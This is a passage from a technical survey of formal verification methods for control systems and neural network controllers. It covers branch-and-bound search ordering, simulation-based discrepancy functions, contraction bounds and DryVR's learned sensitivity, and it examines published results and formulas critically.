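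Primal bounds can also rank subproblems. A cell where the attack reached a margin of 0.01 may be worth examining before one where it got no lower than 2. A bad ranking slows the search but does not affect the verdict.

A primal bound doesn't help discard subproblems when we only need to know whether the margin is always positive. Suppose the best primal bound so far is 0.3. A subproblem with a dual bound of 0.4 cannot contain the minimum, but its positive dual bound already proves it safe. A subproblem with a dual bound of −0.1 has to stay on the list however many safe runs it contains, because a violation could lie between them. Bunel and colleagues therefore initialize the upper bound to zero when they need only the sign of the minimum.

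### Where a sample can discard a cell

When the aim is to compute the minimum itself, a good sample does let the algorithm discard cells. Suppose we want the minimum of 0.8 − x⁺ to within 0.01. The run from x = 1 gives a value of 0.3, which becomes the incumbent, the best value so far. After the first bisection, [0, 0.5] has a dual bound of 0.3, so no point in it has a value below the incumbent and we can drop it. We can drop [0.5, 0.75] after the second bisection for the same reason. Each bisection leaves only the cell next to x = 1, and after six bisections its dual bound is within 0.008 of the incumbent.

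ReachLipBnB applies branch and bound to reachability analysis. At each time step, it minimises and maximises the next state along several directions, which gives the sides of an enclosing box. Sampled trajectories supply the first incumbent. They also set the box's rotation, so that it fits a tilted reachable set more closely. The enclosure is sound for any rotation. For a double integrator over five steps, tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.001 increased the number of branches from about 1,100 to 8,800, but the running time rose only from 0.99 to 1.52 seconds. The greedy simulation-guided method took 0.89 seconds on the same problem.

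How much computation the incumbent saves depends on the order of the search. If the algorithm always split the single cell with the lowest dual bound, it would never reach a cell whose dual bound is above the true minimum, so discarding such cells would save only memory. Entesari and colleagues split up to 512 cells at a time, so discarding cells also saves computation.

A faulty sample need not make the result unsound even here. If U is the incumbent, every discarded cell has a dual bound above U, so the true minimum is at least the smaller of U and the lowest dual bound among the remaining cells. This holds for any U, even one from a broken simulator, so the result is sound as long as the tool reports the smaller of the two values. The ReachLipBnB algorithm, as printed, does not do this. It also appears to apply the one-step objective to sampled states that have already taken the step,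 which could give an incumbent below the true minimum and a reachable set that is too small. This is probably a notation error, but it is worth checking before implementing the method.

### Searching the most suspicious subproblems first

The basic loop does not specify which subproblem to take next. Many implementations use first come, first served, which may leave an obvious violation waiting behind hundreds of harmless subproblems. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, introduce ABONN, which gives each open subproblem the score

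λ·depth/K + (1 − λ)·p/p_min.

Here depth is the number of splits that led to the subproblem, K is the number of neurons, p is the subproblem's negative dual bound, p_min is the lowest such bound, and λ is 0.5 by default. A very negative dual bound suggests a violation, and greater depth makes one more credible because each split removes some of the bound's looseness. After 20 splits in a network of 6,244 neurons, the depth term contributes only 0.0016, while the other term can reach 0.5, so depth mostly acts as a tie-breaker.

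ABONN explores the subproblems by Monte Carlo tree search, which favours branches with high scores but adds a bonus for branches it has rarely visited. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) uses the same score in a tool called Oliva. Oliva's greedy version always follows the higher score. The other version uses simulated annealing, so it often chooses branches at random early on and becomes greedier over time. In both tools, the concrete points come from the relaxation.

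Both studies test whether small changes to an image can alter a classifier's answer, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The table shows how many problems each method solved, counting both proofs and refutations.

| Study and images | Problems | First come, first served | α,β-CROWN | Suspicious first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABONN, handwritten digits | 216 | 154 | 139 | 149 |
| ABONN, colour photographs | 336 | 76 | 110 | 248 |
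| Oliva, handwritten digits | 178 | 161 | 131 | 162 (greedy), 152 (annealing) |
| Oliva, colour photographs | 512 | 115 | 176 | 377 (greedy), 358 (annealing) |

The new order makes little difference on the smaller digit networks but a large difference on the colour images. ABONN's headline speed-ups over the basic order are 15.2× for digits and 24.7× for colour images. Oliva's largest speed-up is about 80×, but its median is only 2.2×.

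Most of the benefit comes from violated properties. On one colour-image network, Oliva's median speed-up for violated instances was about 3, while for proved instances Zhang and colleagues found it "generally on par" with the basic order. This is expected, because if no counterexample exists, the loop has to prove every piece, and the order does not change which pieces these are, provided the choice of neuron to split depends only on the subproblem. However, ABONN was faster on proved instances of one colour-image network. Fukuda and colleagues call this surprising and suspect an interaction with the rule that selects neurons.

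The order can also slow the search. On its worst problem, Oliva was 50 times slower than the basic order (a speed-up of 0.02), probably because the score led it away from a counterexample that the basic order reached early. Random restarts can help in such cases. On 34 violated problems, repeated runs of the annealing version found several counterexamples that ABONN missed, though the comparison favors the annealing version because it had five attempts to ABONN's one.

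Neither study reports how many of the violated problems a gradient attack alone would have refuted. If the attack would have refuted most of them within seconds, running it first would make much of the reordering unnecessary.

### Branch and bound over a whole control loop

ABONN and Oliva verify a network in isolation. CLIPPER, by Akinwande and colleagues, applies branch and bound to a single graph of the whole control loop. It encloses every nonlinear term of the plant between two linear functions, as linear bound propagation does for neurons, and computes the dual bound with a backward pass through the graph.

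CLIPPER first runs a quick but loose step-by-step analysis, then uses the joint analysis to tighten only the steps where the specification check fails. It computes how strongly the dual bound depends on each state variable and neuron in the graph and splits the one with the largest effect.

When branch and bound splits a state in the middle of the horizon, some points in the resulting regions may be unreachable and so can't serve as counterexamples. In the running example, the naive enclosure after one step is [−0.5, 1]. Suppose the state after two steps must be at most 0.4. Starting the second step from 0.9, which lies in the enclosure, gives 0.45, which exceeds this limit. But the system never reaches 0.9 after one step, and its true maximum after two steps is 0.25. A valid primal bound has to come from a complete trajectory that starts in the initial set. CLIPPER's algorithm ensures this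 by accepting a counterexample only as an initial state together with a sequence of disturbances.

The algorithm includes a check for counterexamples, but Akinwande and colleagues do not explain how it searches for them. Separately, in their experiments, they ran the same random trajectory sampler on every benchmark and flagged four specifications as false. These samples did not guide CLIPPER's splits or tighten its bounds. The team also bypassed CORA's simulations and switched off CROWN-Reach's, so that the timings measured reachable-set computation for every tool.

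CLIPPER proved six of the eight remaining specifications. The table gives times in seconds, and a dash means no tool in that column produced a proof.

| Benchmark | CLIPPER | CORA | Fastest other tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 (immrax) |
| Cart with rotating weight, stay in a box | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 (immrax) |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | – | 2.4 (CROWN-Reach) |
| Unicycle | 79.1 | 13.3 | 3,941 (OvertPoly) |
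| Robot navigation, standard controller | 865.1 | 265.1 | – |
| Robot navigation, "robust" controller | 105.5 | 7.4 | – |
| Quadrotor | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | – | – | – |

CORA is faster on the unicycle and navigation benchmarks, where the reachable set rotates. CLIPPER reports its sets as axis-aligned boxes, so it needs more splits to offset the wrapping effect. With the same number of pieces, splitting intermediate states gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting the initial set alone, but took 15 to 25 per cent more time.

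These results apply to a simplified plant that advances by Euler's method, which changes some of the answers. The original benchmarks, from the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, use continuous-time plants. The sampler flagged four specifications as false, but Sasaki and colleagues report that other tools proved three of them in continuous time. Two of these specifications require the cart to reach a goal. The cart oscillates, and Euler's method with the listed step of 0.5 seconds enlarges the oscillation by about 12 per cent per step, or threefold over ten steps.

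The settings listed for the cart that must stay in a box cannot be right. The box ends at −2, but with a one-second step, the cart's position passes −2.3 after three steps from every initial state, whatever the controller does. Five tools nevertheless report a proof, so the experiment probably used a smaller step and covered a shorter time than the printed 20 seconds.

CLIPPER never split a neuron on these benchmarks. The controllers are small, and most of the looseness comes from the plant. In the unicycle controller, only 7 of the 500 neurons were unstable during the first pass. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well the combined splitting would work for a large controller.

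Akinwande and colleagues also tried a larger network, which brakes a car using generated camera images. An earlier study had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and run 5,000 simulations from each. The study aimed to classify every cell, so one violating run was enough to mark its starting cell unsafe. After simulation and formal analysis, 3,868 cells were still undecided. CLIPPER's developers proved 1,116 of these safe, but 1,105 of those results appear to follow from a simple argument about the car's motion that requires no analysis of the network. The network analysis added only about 11, in experiments that took 120 hours on a powerful graphics processor. The developers expect the other 2,752 cells to need neuron splits.

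## Extending one simulation to its neighbours with a discrepancy function

In branch and bound, a safe run proves nothing about the initial states next to it. But if we can prove a limit on how far apart two trajectories drift, one simulation covers a whole ball of initial states. The simulation must then be correct, because an error in it can lead to a false verdict of "safe". This cannot happen in branch and bound, where samples only guide the splitting.

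### The definition

Let ξ(x, t) be the state that the system reaches at time t from the initial state x. Fan and Mitra (2015), in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*, define a discrepancy function as a continuous function β(x, x′, t) with two properties:

- ‖ξ(x, t) − ξ(x′, t)‖ ≤ β(x, x′, t) for every pair of initial states and every time t > 0.
- For any fixed t, β(x, x′, t) tends to zero as x approaches x′.

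The first property makes β a bound on the distance between trajectories. The second ensures smaller balls of initial states give tighter results. Neither requires the trajectories to converge over time, so an unstable system can have a discrepancy function. If the properties hold only for initial states in some compact set K, the function is called K-local.

In the running example, x⁺ = x − 0.5·ReLU(x), the plant term has slope 1 and the network term has slope at most 0.5 in magnitude. Adding these magnitudes gives a Lipschitz constant of 1.5, so the distance between two trajectories grows by at most a factor of 1.5 per step. A ball with centre 0.5 and radius 0.5 covers the initial set [0, 1]. After five steps, the trajectory from the centre is at about 0.016 and the radius has grown to 0.5 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 3.8. The resulting enclosure, roughly [−3.8, 3.8], is sound but too loose to be useful. With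 the true local slope of 0.5, the radius instead shrinks to 0.5 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.016, and the enclosure is [0, 0.031], which is the exact reachable set.

### Cover, simulate, enlarge, refine

Given a discrepancy function, the verification algorithm works as follows:

1. Cover the initial set with balls of radius δ.
2. Simulate the system from the centre of each ball with a guaranteed error bound. The result is a sequence of small sets R₀, R₁, …, each of which contains the true state at its sampling time. The convex hull of two successive sets contains the trajectory between them.
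3. Enlarge these sets by the largest value of β between the centre and any other point of the ball. The enlarged sets form a reach tube for the whole ball.
4. If the tube does not touch the unsafe set, remove the ball from the list.
5. If some R_k, without enlargement, lies entirely inside the unsafe set, stop and report a counterexample.
6. Otherwise, replace the ball with balls of half the radius, halve the permitted simulation error and try again.
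7. When no balls are left, return "safe".

Suppose the state in the running example must be at most 0.1 after five steps. With the slope of 0.5, one simulation proves this. With the Lipschitz constant of 1.5, every ball fails until the radius shrinks to 1/128. By then the algorithm has 64 balls and has run 127 simulations, including those for the larger balls.

### Soundness and relative completeness

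The verdict "safe" is correct because every trajectory from the initial set stays inside a tube that does not touch the unsafe set. The balls cover the initial set, so any initial state x₀ lies in a ball with some centre θ. The validated simulation contains the true trajectory from θ, and the trajectory from x₀ is within β(θ, x₀, t) of that true trajectory at every time t. The trajectory from x₀ therefore stays inside the tube for that ball.

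The verdict "unsafe" is correct because a validated simulation that lies entirely in the unsafe set at some moment proves a violation, provided that θ belongs to the initial set. A carelessly chosen cover might not ensure this.

Fan and Mitra also state a partial guarantee of termination, called relative completeness. It requires a safe system to be robustly safe, meaning that for some ε > 0 every state within ε of the reachable set is also safe. As the balls shrink, the discrepancy and the simulation error tend to zero, so every tube eventually fits inside this margin and the algorithm returns "safe". If the system is unsafe and the unsafe set is open, a small ball around a violating trajectory will eventually produce an R_k that is entirely unsafe.

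Without a margin, the algorithm may run forever. In the running example, suppose the unsafe states after one step are those above 0.5. The system is safe, but its largest reachable value is exactly 0.5. With a slope bound of 0.6, the ball of radius δ next to x = 1 has an upper bound of 0.5 + 0.1δ, which exceeds 0.5 however small δ is.

A thin margin also makes the proof slower. Fan and Mitra tested a robot arm whose angle must not exceed a threshold. The proof took 5 simulations when the threshold was 3, but 29 at 2.17 and 161 at 2.15. The property was false at 2.14, where the algorithm found a violation after 45 simulations, and at 2.1, where the first simulation violated it.

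### From linear systems to nonlinear ones

Girard and Pappas (2006), in *Verification Using Simulation*, presented what they describe as the first simulation-based method with a completeness guarantee for systems with infinitely many states. They use approximate bisimulation, which bounds how much the behaviour of nearby states can differ, to draw conclusions about the neighbourhood of each simulated trajectory. For linear systems that are robustly safe or robustly unsafe, they bound the number of simulations in terms of the distance between the reachable set and the unsafe set.

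In 2007, Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler proposed a method based on sensitivity, which also works with nonlinear simulators. Dang, Donzé and colleagues (2008), in *Sensitive State-Space Exploration*, explain it and extend it to changing inputs. The sensitivity matrix S(t) is the derivative of ξ(x, t) with respect to x. It starts as the identity matrix and obeys

dS/dt = J·S,

where J is the Jacobian of the dynamics, the matrix of all their partial derivatives, along the simulated trajectory. A numerical solver can compute S together with the trajectory. The method then maps the initial ball through S to estimate the reachable set.

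This estimate is exact for linear dynamics, with or without a constant term. For nonlinear dynamics it omits second- and higher-order terms, so it can be too small. For example, the solution of dx/dt = x² from initial state x₀ is x₀/(1 − x₀t). The sensitivity at the centre x₀ = 0 is 1 at all times, so the method predicts that the initial interval [−0.5, 0.5] is still [−0.5, 0.5] at time 1. But the trajectory from 0.5 has reached 1 by then. Refining the cover reduces this error roughly in proportion to the square of the radius, but there is no proof that the remaining error is harmless.

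Duggirala, Mitra and Viswanathan (2013), in *Verification of Annotated Models from Executions*, introduced the discrepancy function to close this gap. The user supplies one as an annotation, much as a programmer might supply a loop invariant to help prove a program correct. Their tool, C2E2 (Check Execute Compare Engine), gets its simulations from VNODE-LP, a solver that bounds its own numerical errors. If the balls shrink to 10⁻⁷ without a verdict, C2E2 stops and reports that the system is not robust.

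With an annotation, the user is responsible for making sure that β is valid, because an invalid β invalidates the proof. Fan and Mitra therefore compute a local discrepancy function automatically along each simulation.

### Why some bounds can shrink

Let y = x − x′ be the difference between two trajectories x and x′. The distance ‖y‖ changes according to their relative velocity, f(x) − f(x′). A Lipschitz constant L for f limits the length of this velocity to L‖y‖ but does not restrict its direction, so we have to assume that the trajectories move straight apart. This gives the bound ‖y(0)‖e^(Lt), which never shrinks because L cannot be negative.

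The Jacobian does contain information about direction. By the mean value theorem, the relative velocity equals A·y, where A is the average of the Jacobian over the line between the two states. Therefore

d‖y‖²/dt = yᵀ(A + Aᵀ)y ≤ 2b‖y‖²,

where b is an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian's symmetric part, ½(J + Jᵀ), over a convex set that contains both trajectories. Integrating gives ‖y(t)‖ ≤ ‖y(0)‖e^(bt). If the states move towards each other in every direction, b can be negative and the bound shrinks. For dx/dt = −x, for instance, L = 1 but b = −1. After five seconds the Lipschitz bound has grown 148-fold, while the eigenvalue bound has fallen to 0.7 per cent of the initial distance, which is exact.

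*Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) calls this eigenvalue by its standard name, the "matrix measure", and defines it as the rate at which the norm of I + εA changes as ε increases from zero. That norm starts at 1 and can fall, so the matrix measure can be negative, unlike the norm of A.

A contraction metric is a third option. It measures the difference y by √(yᵀMy), where M is a positive definite matrix that may vary with the state. The right M can show that trajectories converge even if their ordinary distance sometimes grows. Duggirala and colleagues compare the options on a damped electrical circuit,

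du/dt = v, dv/dt = −2u − 2v.

The circuit's Lipschitz constant is 2.92. The largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of its Jacobian is 0.118, which is positive even though the circuit is stable. With the constant metric given for the circuit, the M-distance shrinks at a rate of at least 0.25. Converting this to ordinary distance multiplies the bound by about 2.07. The table shows the resulting bounds on the distance between two trajectories after five seconds, relative to their initial distance.

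| Bound | Growth factor after 5 s |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | about 2.2 million |
| Largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part | 1.8 |
| Contraction metric | 0.59 |
| Exact worst case | 0.017 |

Duggirala and colleagues had to prove that u does not exceed 3 between times 1 and 1.2 for starting values between 3 and 5. This took 70 simulations with the Lipschitz bound and 10 with the contraction metric. The difference is modest because the horizon is short.

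### Finding the rate along a simulation

To bound the eigenvalue, we need a set that contains both trajectories, but such a set is what we want to compute in the first place. Fan and Mitra avoid this circularity by working in short time steps. Let Δ be the current radius, ε the simulation error and τ the length of the step. Their algorithm does the following at each step:

1. Use the Lipschitz constant to find a coarse enclosure. Take the convex hull of the simulated sets at the start and end of the step, and enlarge it by (Δ + ε)e^(Lτ).
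2. Compute the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian's symmetric part at the centre of this enclosure.
3. Bound how much the symmetric part can differ from its central value anywhere in the enclosure. Add this bound to the eigenvalue to get the rate b.
4. Replace the radius by (Δ + ε)e^(bτ) and move on to the next step.

The third step is sound because adding a symmetric matrix E to another symmetric matrix changes each eigenvalue by at most the norm of E, by a theorem from matrix perturbation theory. The Lipschitz constant can be crude here because it is used to bound growth over only one step. If L = 3 and τ = 0.01, the coarse enclosure is only 3 per cent wider than the starting radius requires, and the next step starts from the tighter radius.

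The eigenvalue bound is still very loose for some oscillating systems. In Fan and Mitra's example, dx₁/dt = 3x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁, trajectories follow ellipses, so the distance between any two stays bounded. But the symmetric part of the system's matrix has an eigenvalue of 1, so the bound grows by a factor of about 22,000 in ten seconds. A linear change of coordinates turns the ellipses into circles and keeps the distance constant. Converting back to the original coordinates multiplies the bound by √3, so it never exceeds 1.73 times the initial distance.

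Each change of coordinates multiplies the radius by such a factor. Twenty changes at √3 each would multiply it by 59,049, so Fan and Mitra keep the same coordinates for several steps. Their printed pseudocode for this version symmetrises the Jacobian before transforming it, but an implementation should transform it first, as their proof does.

### Dimensions and running times

Fan and Mitra compared their method with Flow*, a set-based reachability tool, over a horizon of ten seconds with a time limit of 30 minutes. All the systems they tested are safe, but the unsafe set lies close to the reachable states.

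| System | State variables | Simulations | Time (s) | Time without coordinate change (s) | Flow* (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 9 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 11.2 |
| Lorenz attractor | 3 | 570 | 14.0 | 72.0 | 53.4 |
| Robot arm | 4 | 81 | 4.7 | 47.9 | 169 |
| Sinusoidal tracking | 6 | 185 | 13.2 | 97.0 | 258 |
| Fixed-wing drone | 7 | 321 | 20.8 | timed out | timed out |
| Helicopter (linear) | 28 | 585 | 67.7 | timed out | timed out |

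The helicopter result probably doesn't show that the method scales to high-dimensional initial sets. Covering a 28-dimensional ball with balls of half the radius takes at least 2²⁸ (about 268 million) of them. The algorithm refined its cover and still needed only 585 simulations, so the initial set presumably varied in just a few of the 28 variables.

In the drone experiments, a slightly larger initial set could require far more simulations and time. The proof took 257 simulations and 16 seconds for a set of diameter 40, but 24,001 simulations and 25 minutes for diameter 50. A longer horizon was much less of a problem. With a small initial set, extending the horizon from 10 to 100 seconds left the number of simulations at 321 and increased the time about ninefold.

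The timed runs were not complete proofs, because Fan and Mitra used the error tolerance of Matlab's standard solver as the simulation error, and the solver targets that tolerance but does not guarantee it. They planned to switch to rigorous solvers. They also supplied the Jacobian, the Lipschitz constant and routines for maximising the error terms by hand, while Flow* needs only the differential equations.

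The earlier C2E2 experiments did use validated simulations. On a four-variable system of two coupled oscillators, C2E2 ran 62 simulations in 1.4 seconds, while Flow* took 91 seconds. On a six-variable tracking problem, C2E2 took 3.7 seconds and Flow* took 49. These times exclude the effort of finding the annotations. Duggirala and colleagues also ran Breach, a sensitivity-based tool, and observed no wrong verdicts, even though its method is unsound for nonlinear systems.

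### Bounding the Jacobian of a neural controller

None of those benchmarks contains a neural network. If a network π acts continuously on a plant dx/dt = f(x, u), the Jacobian of the closed loop is

∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)·Dπ(x),

where Dπ is the Jacobian of the network. A discrepancy proof needs bounds on this matrix over a whole region, so evaluating Dπ at the simulated states is not enough.

The simplest approach uses only the size of Dπ. In their work on contraction-guided splitting, Harapanahalli and colleagues prove that the closed loop's expansion rate is at most the plant's own rate plus the plant's sensitivity to the command times a Lipschitz bound for the network. This bound is easy to compute, but it ignores the sign of the feedback, so a stabilising controller raises it just as a destabilising one would. For dx/dt = u with u = −0.5x, trajectories converge at a rate of 0.5, but the formula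 guarantees only that they diverge at a rate of at most 0.5.

To keep the sign, we can bound each entry of Dπ separately. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (Davydov, 2025) does this layer by layer. The network's Jacobian is a product of weight matrices alternating with diagonal matrices of activation-function slopes. Interval arithmetic first bounds every neuron's pre-activation value over the region, which gives a smallest and largest slope for each neuron. Replacing the slopes with these ranges and multiplying the resulting interval matrices and the weight matrices in order bounds every entry of Dπ.

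Davydov assumes smooth activation functions. A ReLU's slope is fixed if the neuron is stable but can be anywhere in [0, 1] if it is unstable. In the running example, the neuron is active on [0, 1], so the loop's slope is exactly 0.5. If the ball were [−0.1, 1.1], the slope could be anything from 0.5 to 1, and we could no longer prove that the trajectories converge. Smaller balls therefore help by reducing both the initial distance and the number of unstable neurons.

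We then need the largest eigenvalue that any matrix within these bounds can have. Davydov replaces every off-diagonal entry by the largest absolute value it can take, which leaves a single matrix to check. The test is fast but can overestimate the largest eigenvalue even when the bounds are exact. For instance, the 3 × 3 matrix whose entries are all −1 has no positive eigenvalue, but after the replacement its largest eigenvalue is 1.

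Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, compute the worst case exactly. An interval matrix with n rows has up to 2^(n²) corners, about 10³⁰ for n = 10. They use an older theorem by Jiří Rohn to show that checking 2ⁿ of these corners is enough, which is 1,024 for n = 10, and a graphics processor can check them in parallel. They also rearrange the contraction condition so that fewer variables are repeated. In a one-dimensional example, this narrows the computed interval from [−5.75, 1.5], which does not prove contraction, to [−5, 0], which does.

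They put this test into the training objective and learn a controller and a contraction metric together. For a drone with ten state variables, training took 644 seconds and ended with a proof that covers a large region, including positions within 10 of the origin on each axis and roll and pitch angles of up to π/8. Both networks have two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

The proved rate is only 0.1 per second, and converting the metric to ordinary distance can multiply the bound by √50, about 7.1. The bound on the distance between two trajectories therefore takes almost 20 seconds to fall below their initial distance. The guarantee holds only while the trajectories stay in the region. Harapanahalli and colleagues have not proved that the trajectories stay there, and some of their simulated runs left the region before returning.

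For a single simulated trajectory, we can close this gap by checking that the whole tube around it fits inside the region. The limits on roll and pitch restrict the tube's radius to 0.39. By the simplest estimate, which divides this radius by 7.1, the proof covers only initial states within 0.056 of the simulated one, in a distance that mixes metres and radians. The result is strong evidence that bounds on the Jacobian can handle ten dimensions, but covering the region with balls this small would be infeasible.

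### Commands that stay constant between samples

A contraction proof that assumes the controller acts continuously may fail for the real loop, which holds each command until the next sampling instant. For example, all trajectories of dx/dt = u with u = −3x converge exponentially at a rate of 3 under continuous control. But if the controller updates u only once per second, the state after each second is x⁺ = x − 3x = −2x, so the distance between trajectories doubles every second.

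One way to handle held commands is to treat them as inputs that differ between the two trajectories. Let λ bound the matrix measure of the plant's Jacobian with respect to its state, let M bound the norm of its Jacobian with respect to the command, and let the network have Lipschitz constant K. Over a hold of length τ, the distance grows at most by the factor

e^(λτ) + M·K·(e^(λτ) − 1)/λ,

where the fraction becomes τ if λ = 0.

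Fan and Mitra give a similar bound for systems with inputs, but it is wrong for some stable plants. For dx/dt = −x + u, consider two trajectories that both start at 0, with u = 1 and u = 0 respectively. After one second they are 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.632 apart, but the printed formula allows at most e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.607. The proof takes an exponential factor out of an integral, which is valid only if the exponential's rate is not negative, and here the rate is −0.5. The error does not affect their main algorithm, which is for systems without inputs.

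Even the correct formula does not account for the sign of the feedback. In the running example, the plant is dx/dt = u with a hold of one second, so λ = 0, M = 1 and K = 0.5. The factor is therefore 1.5, the same Lipschitz constant that produced the radius of 3.8 at the start.

A better bound comes from differentiating the complete step from one sampling instant to the next. Its Jacobian is

Φ_x + Φ_u·Dπ(x),

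where Φ_x and Φ_u are the sensitivities of the plant's final state to its initial state and to the command. In the running example this is 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5. The largest norm of this matrix over a ball is a valid growth factor for the step, and it can be less than 1. To prove such a bound, we need guaranteed enclosures of all three matrices over the entire ball. Sensitivities from an ordinary solver at the centre would bring back the unsound approximation of the 2007 method.

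Recent tools for held commands tend to propagate sets instead of enlarging simulations. For example, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes the reachable set by a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus a guaranteed error interval. At every sampling instant, CROWN bounds the network's output in the same form, and the tool then propagates the plant until the next instant. The polynomials can preserve the link between state and command, which a Lipschitz constant loses.

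If the controller updates very often, even a short horizon contains many network evaluations. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) shows that existing tools perform poorly on such high-frequency controllers. It treats the control as continuous and replaces the network with a set of linear models, each valid in its own region.

### Controllers that switch

A ReLU network changes slope abruptly, but its output is continuous, so a discrepancy function still exists. This is no longer true if the controller chooses among separate commands, as in the aircraft benchmark, which has nine. Suppose x⁺ = x + 1 for x ≥ 0.5 and x⁺ = x − 1 otherwise. Two nearby states on opposite sides of 0.5 end up about 2 apart, however close they were. No bound on this distance can tend to zero with the initial distance, so shrinking the balls does not help at the boundary.

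The algorithm can instead use a separate discrepancy function for each command, or mode. Duggirala and colleagues do this for systems that follow a known sequence of modes but may switch at any time within given intervals. The tube computed for one mode supplies the initial set for the next. If the accumulated enlargement becomes too large to reach a verdict, the algorithm halves the radius and starts again from the beginning.

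When the state determines the mode, the algorithm must follow every mode that the enlarged tube allows. Fan, Qi and Mitra (2017), in *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning*, point out that over-approximation can create mode changes that no real trajectory makes. With a neural controller, bounds on the output scores can rule out some commands for a ball, and splitting the ball can rule out more. A ball that straddles a real decision boundary still needs at least two tubes, and may need up to 2ᴴ if it straddles one at each of H steps.

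Fan and colleagues apply the approach to emergency braking, where each car switches from cruising to braking after an uncertain reaction time. They have only a black-box simulator of the cars, so their tool DryVR learns the discrepancy function from simulated runs. This makes the guarantee probabilistic.

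## Sensitivity and reachable sets estimated from samples alone

If the plant is a black-box simulator with hundreds of parameters and lookup tables, we can't derive a discrepancy function from equations. We can instead measure how fast simulated trajectories separate and assume that unsimulated ones separate no faster. The rest of the verification algorithm stays the same, but its "safe" verdict now depends on that assumption.

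### Fitting a discrepancy function

Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, take this approach for systems that switch between modes, such as a car that cruises, changes lanes and brakes. The user supplies a simulator for the motion in each mode and a graph of the permitted switches and their times. In each mode, the tool looks for a discrepancy function of the form K·e^(γt) times the initial distance. If d(t) is the distance between two trajectories, taking logarithms turns the condition into

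ln(d(t)/d(0)) ≤ γt + ln K.

For every pair of simulated traces and every sampling time t, DryVR records t and the logarithm on the left as a point in the plane. A valid discrepancy function corresponds to a straight line with no points above it, and a linear program can find one. The original version chooses the line that is lowest at the end of the horizon, which leaves the bound at earlier times undetermined. In their overview of the tool, Fan and colleagues instead minimise the integral of the bound over time. A second form of the discrepancy function uses a separate γ for each time interval. It gave a more precise reach tube for an engine controller but made little difference on the other benchmarks.

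The guarantee is "probably approximately correct". Let ε be the permitted share of points above the line, measured under the distribution from which the points come, and let δ be the permitted probability of drawing a misleading sample. Fan and colleagues state that

k ≥ (1/ε)·ln(1/δ)

independent points are enough. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 300.

This is the earlier bound for a series of safe random runs, solved for the number of runs. It holds for a line fixed in advance, but the algorithm chooses the line after seeing the points. For a line with two free coefficients, the standard theory of optimisation with random constraints gives a failure probability of up to (1 − ε)ᵏ + kε(1 − ε)ᵏ⁻¹. With 300 points, this is about 20 per cent instead of 5, and reducing it to 5 per cent takes 473 points.

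The points also have to be independent. Twenty traces form 190 pairs, each with hundreds or thousands of time points, but only ten pairs can be chosen without reusing a trace. With k = 10 and δ = 0.05, even the printed formula allows 30 per cent of the points to lie above the line.

The experiments look much better than that. Fan and colleagues report that 15 to 20 traces typically give a function that works for nearly 100 per cent of simulations. They tested each learned function on 1,000 fresh traces, comparing all pairs at all time points. The function was correct at 96 per cent of the points with more than 10 training traces, and at over 99.9 per cent with more than 20. This is good evidence that the method suits the automotive models they tried. However, a reach tube fails if its bound is wrong at a single instant. In the extreme case, 99.9 per cent of the points could pass even though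 every pair violates the bound at one time point in 1,000.

### A wrong proof from a nearly correct function

Suppose we widen the initial set of the running example, x⁺ = x − 0.5·ReLU(x), from [0, 1] to [−0.01, 1]. Positive states halve at every step, while negative states stay fixed. Twenty uniformly random initial states are all positive with probability 82 per cent. In that case every sampled distance halves at each step, and the tightest fit is K = 1 with γ = −ln 2. The fitted function is correct for 98 per cent of random pairs.

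Suppose the state after five steps must be at least −0.005. The simulation from the centre of the initial set, 0.495, ends at about 0.0155. The learned function shrinks the radius from 0.505 to 0.0158, so the computed set is about [−0.0003, 0.031] and the tool reports "safe". But the run that starts at −0.01 is still there after five steps, which violates the requirement. Splitting the initial set into smaller balls would fix this only if the tool also simulated a negative state.

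The example also shows why an error rate for pairs is hard to turn into a statement about safety. The algorithm chooses a few centres and enlarges the traces from them, and the bad pairs may be concentrated around one of these centres. Even if ε is correct, we therefore cannot infer from it what share of initial states the tube misses.

The theorem about the verification step guarantees that DryVR's verdicts are sound if every function the tool learns, one for each stage of a manoeuvre, is actually a discrepancy function. DryVR also runs some random simulations before it attempts a proof, and any refutation they produce does not depend on the learned functions.

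DryVR took under four minutes to reach each verdict on Fan and colleagues' benchmarks, none of which is described as having a neural controller. For a 12-stage overtaking manoeuvre, it returned "safe" after 208 seconds for one range of starting positions and "unsafe" after 153 seconds for another.

Fan and colleagues also use the tubes to estimate risk in their emergency-braking study. They divide the initial gap between two cars (40 to 50 metres) and the reaction time (0.7 to 2.4 seconds) into 170 cells. DryVR's output for each cell is either that no collision can occur or a bound on the collision speed. The bound is 17.5 metres per second for a gap of 40 to 41 metres and a reaction time of 2.3 to 2.4 seconds. Weighting the bounds by the probability of each cell gives an average of 2.86 metres per second. This average depends on the assumed distributions of gaps and reaction times and on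 the learned discrepancy functions.

### Learned sensitivity as a guide for simulations

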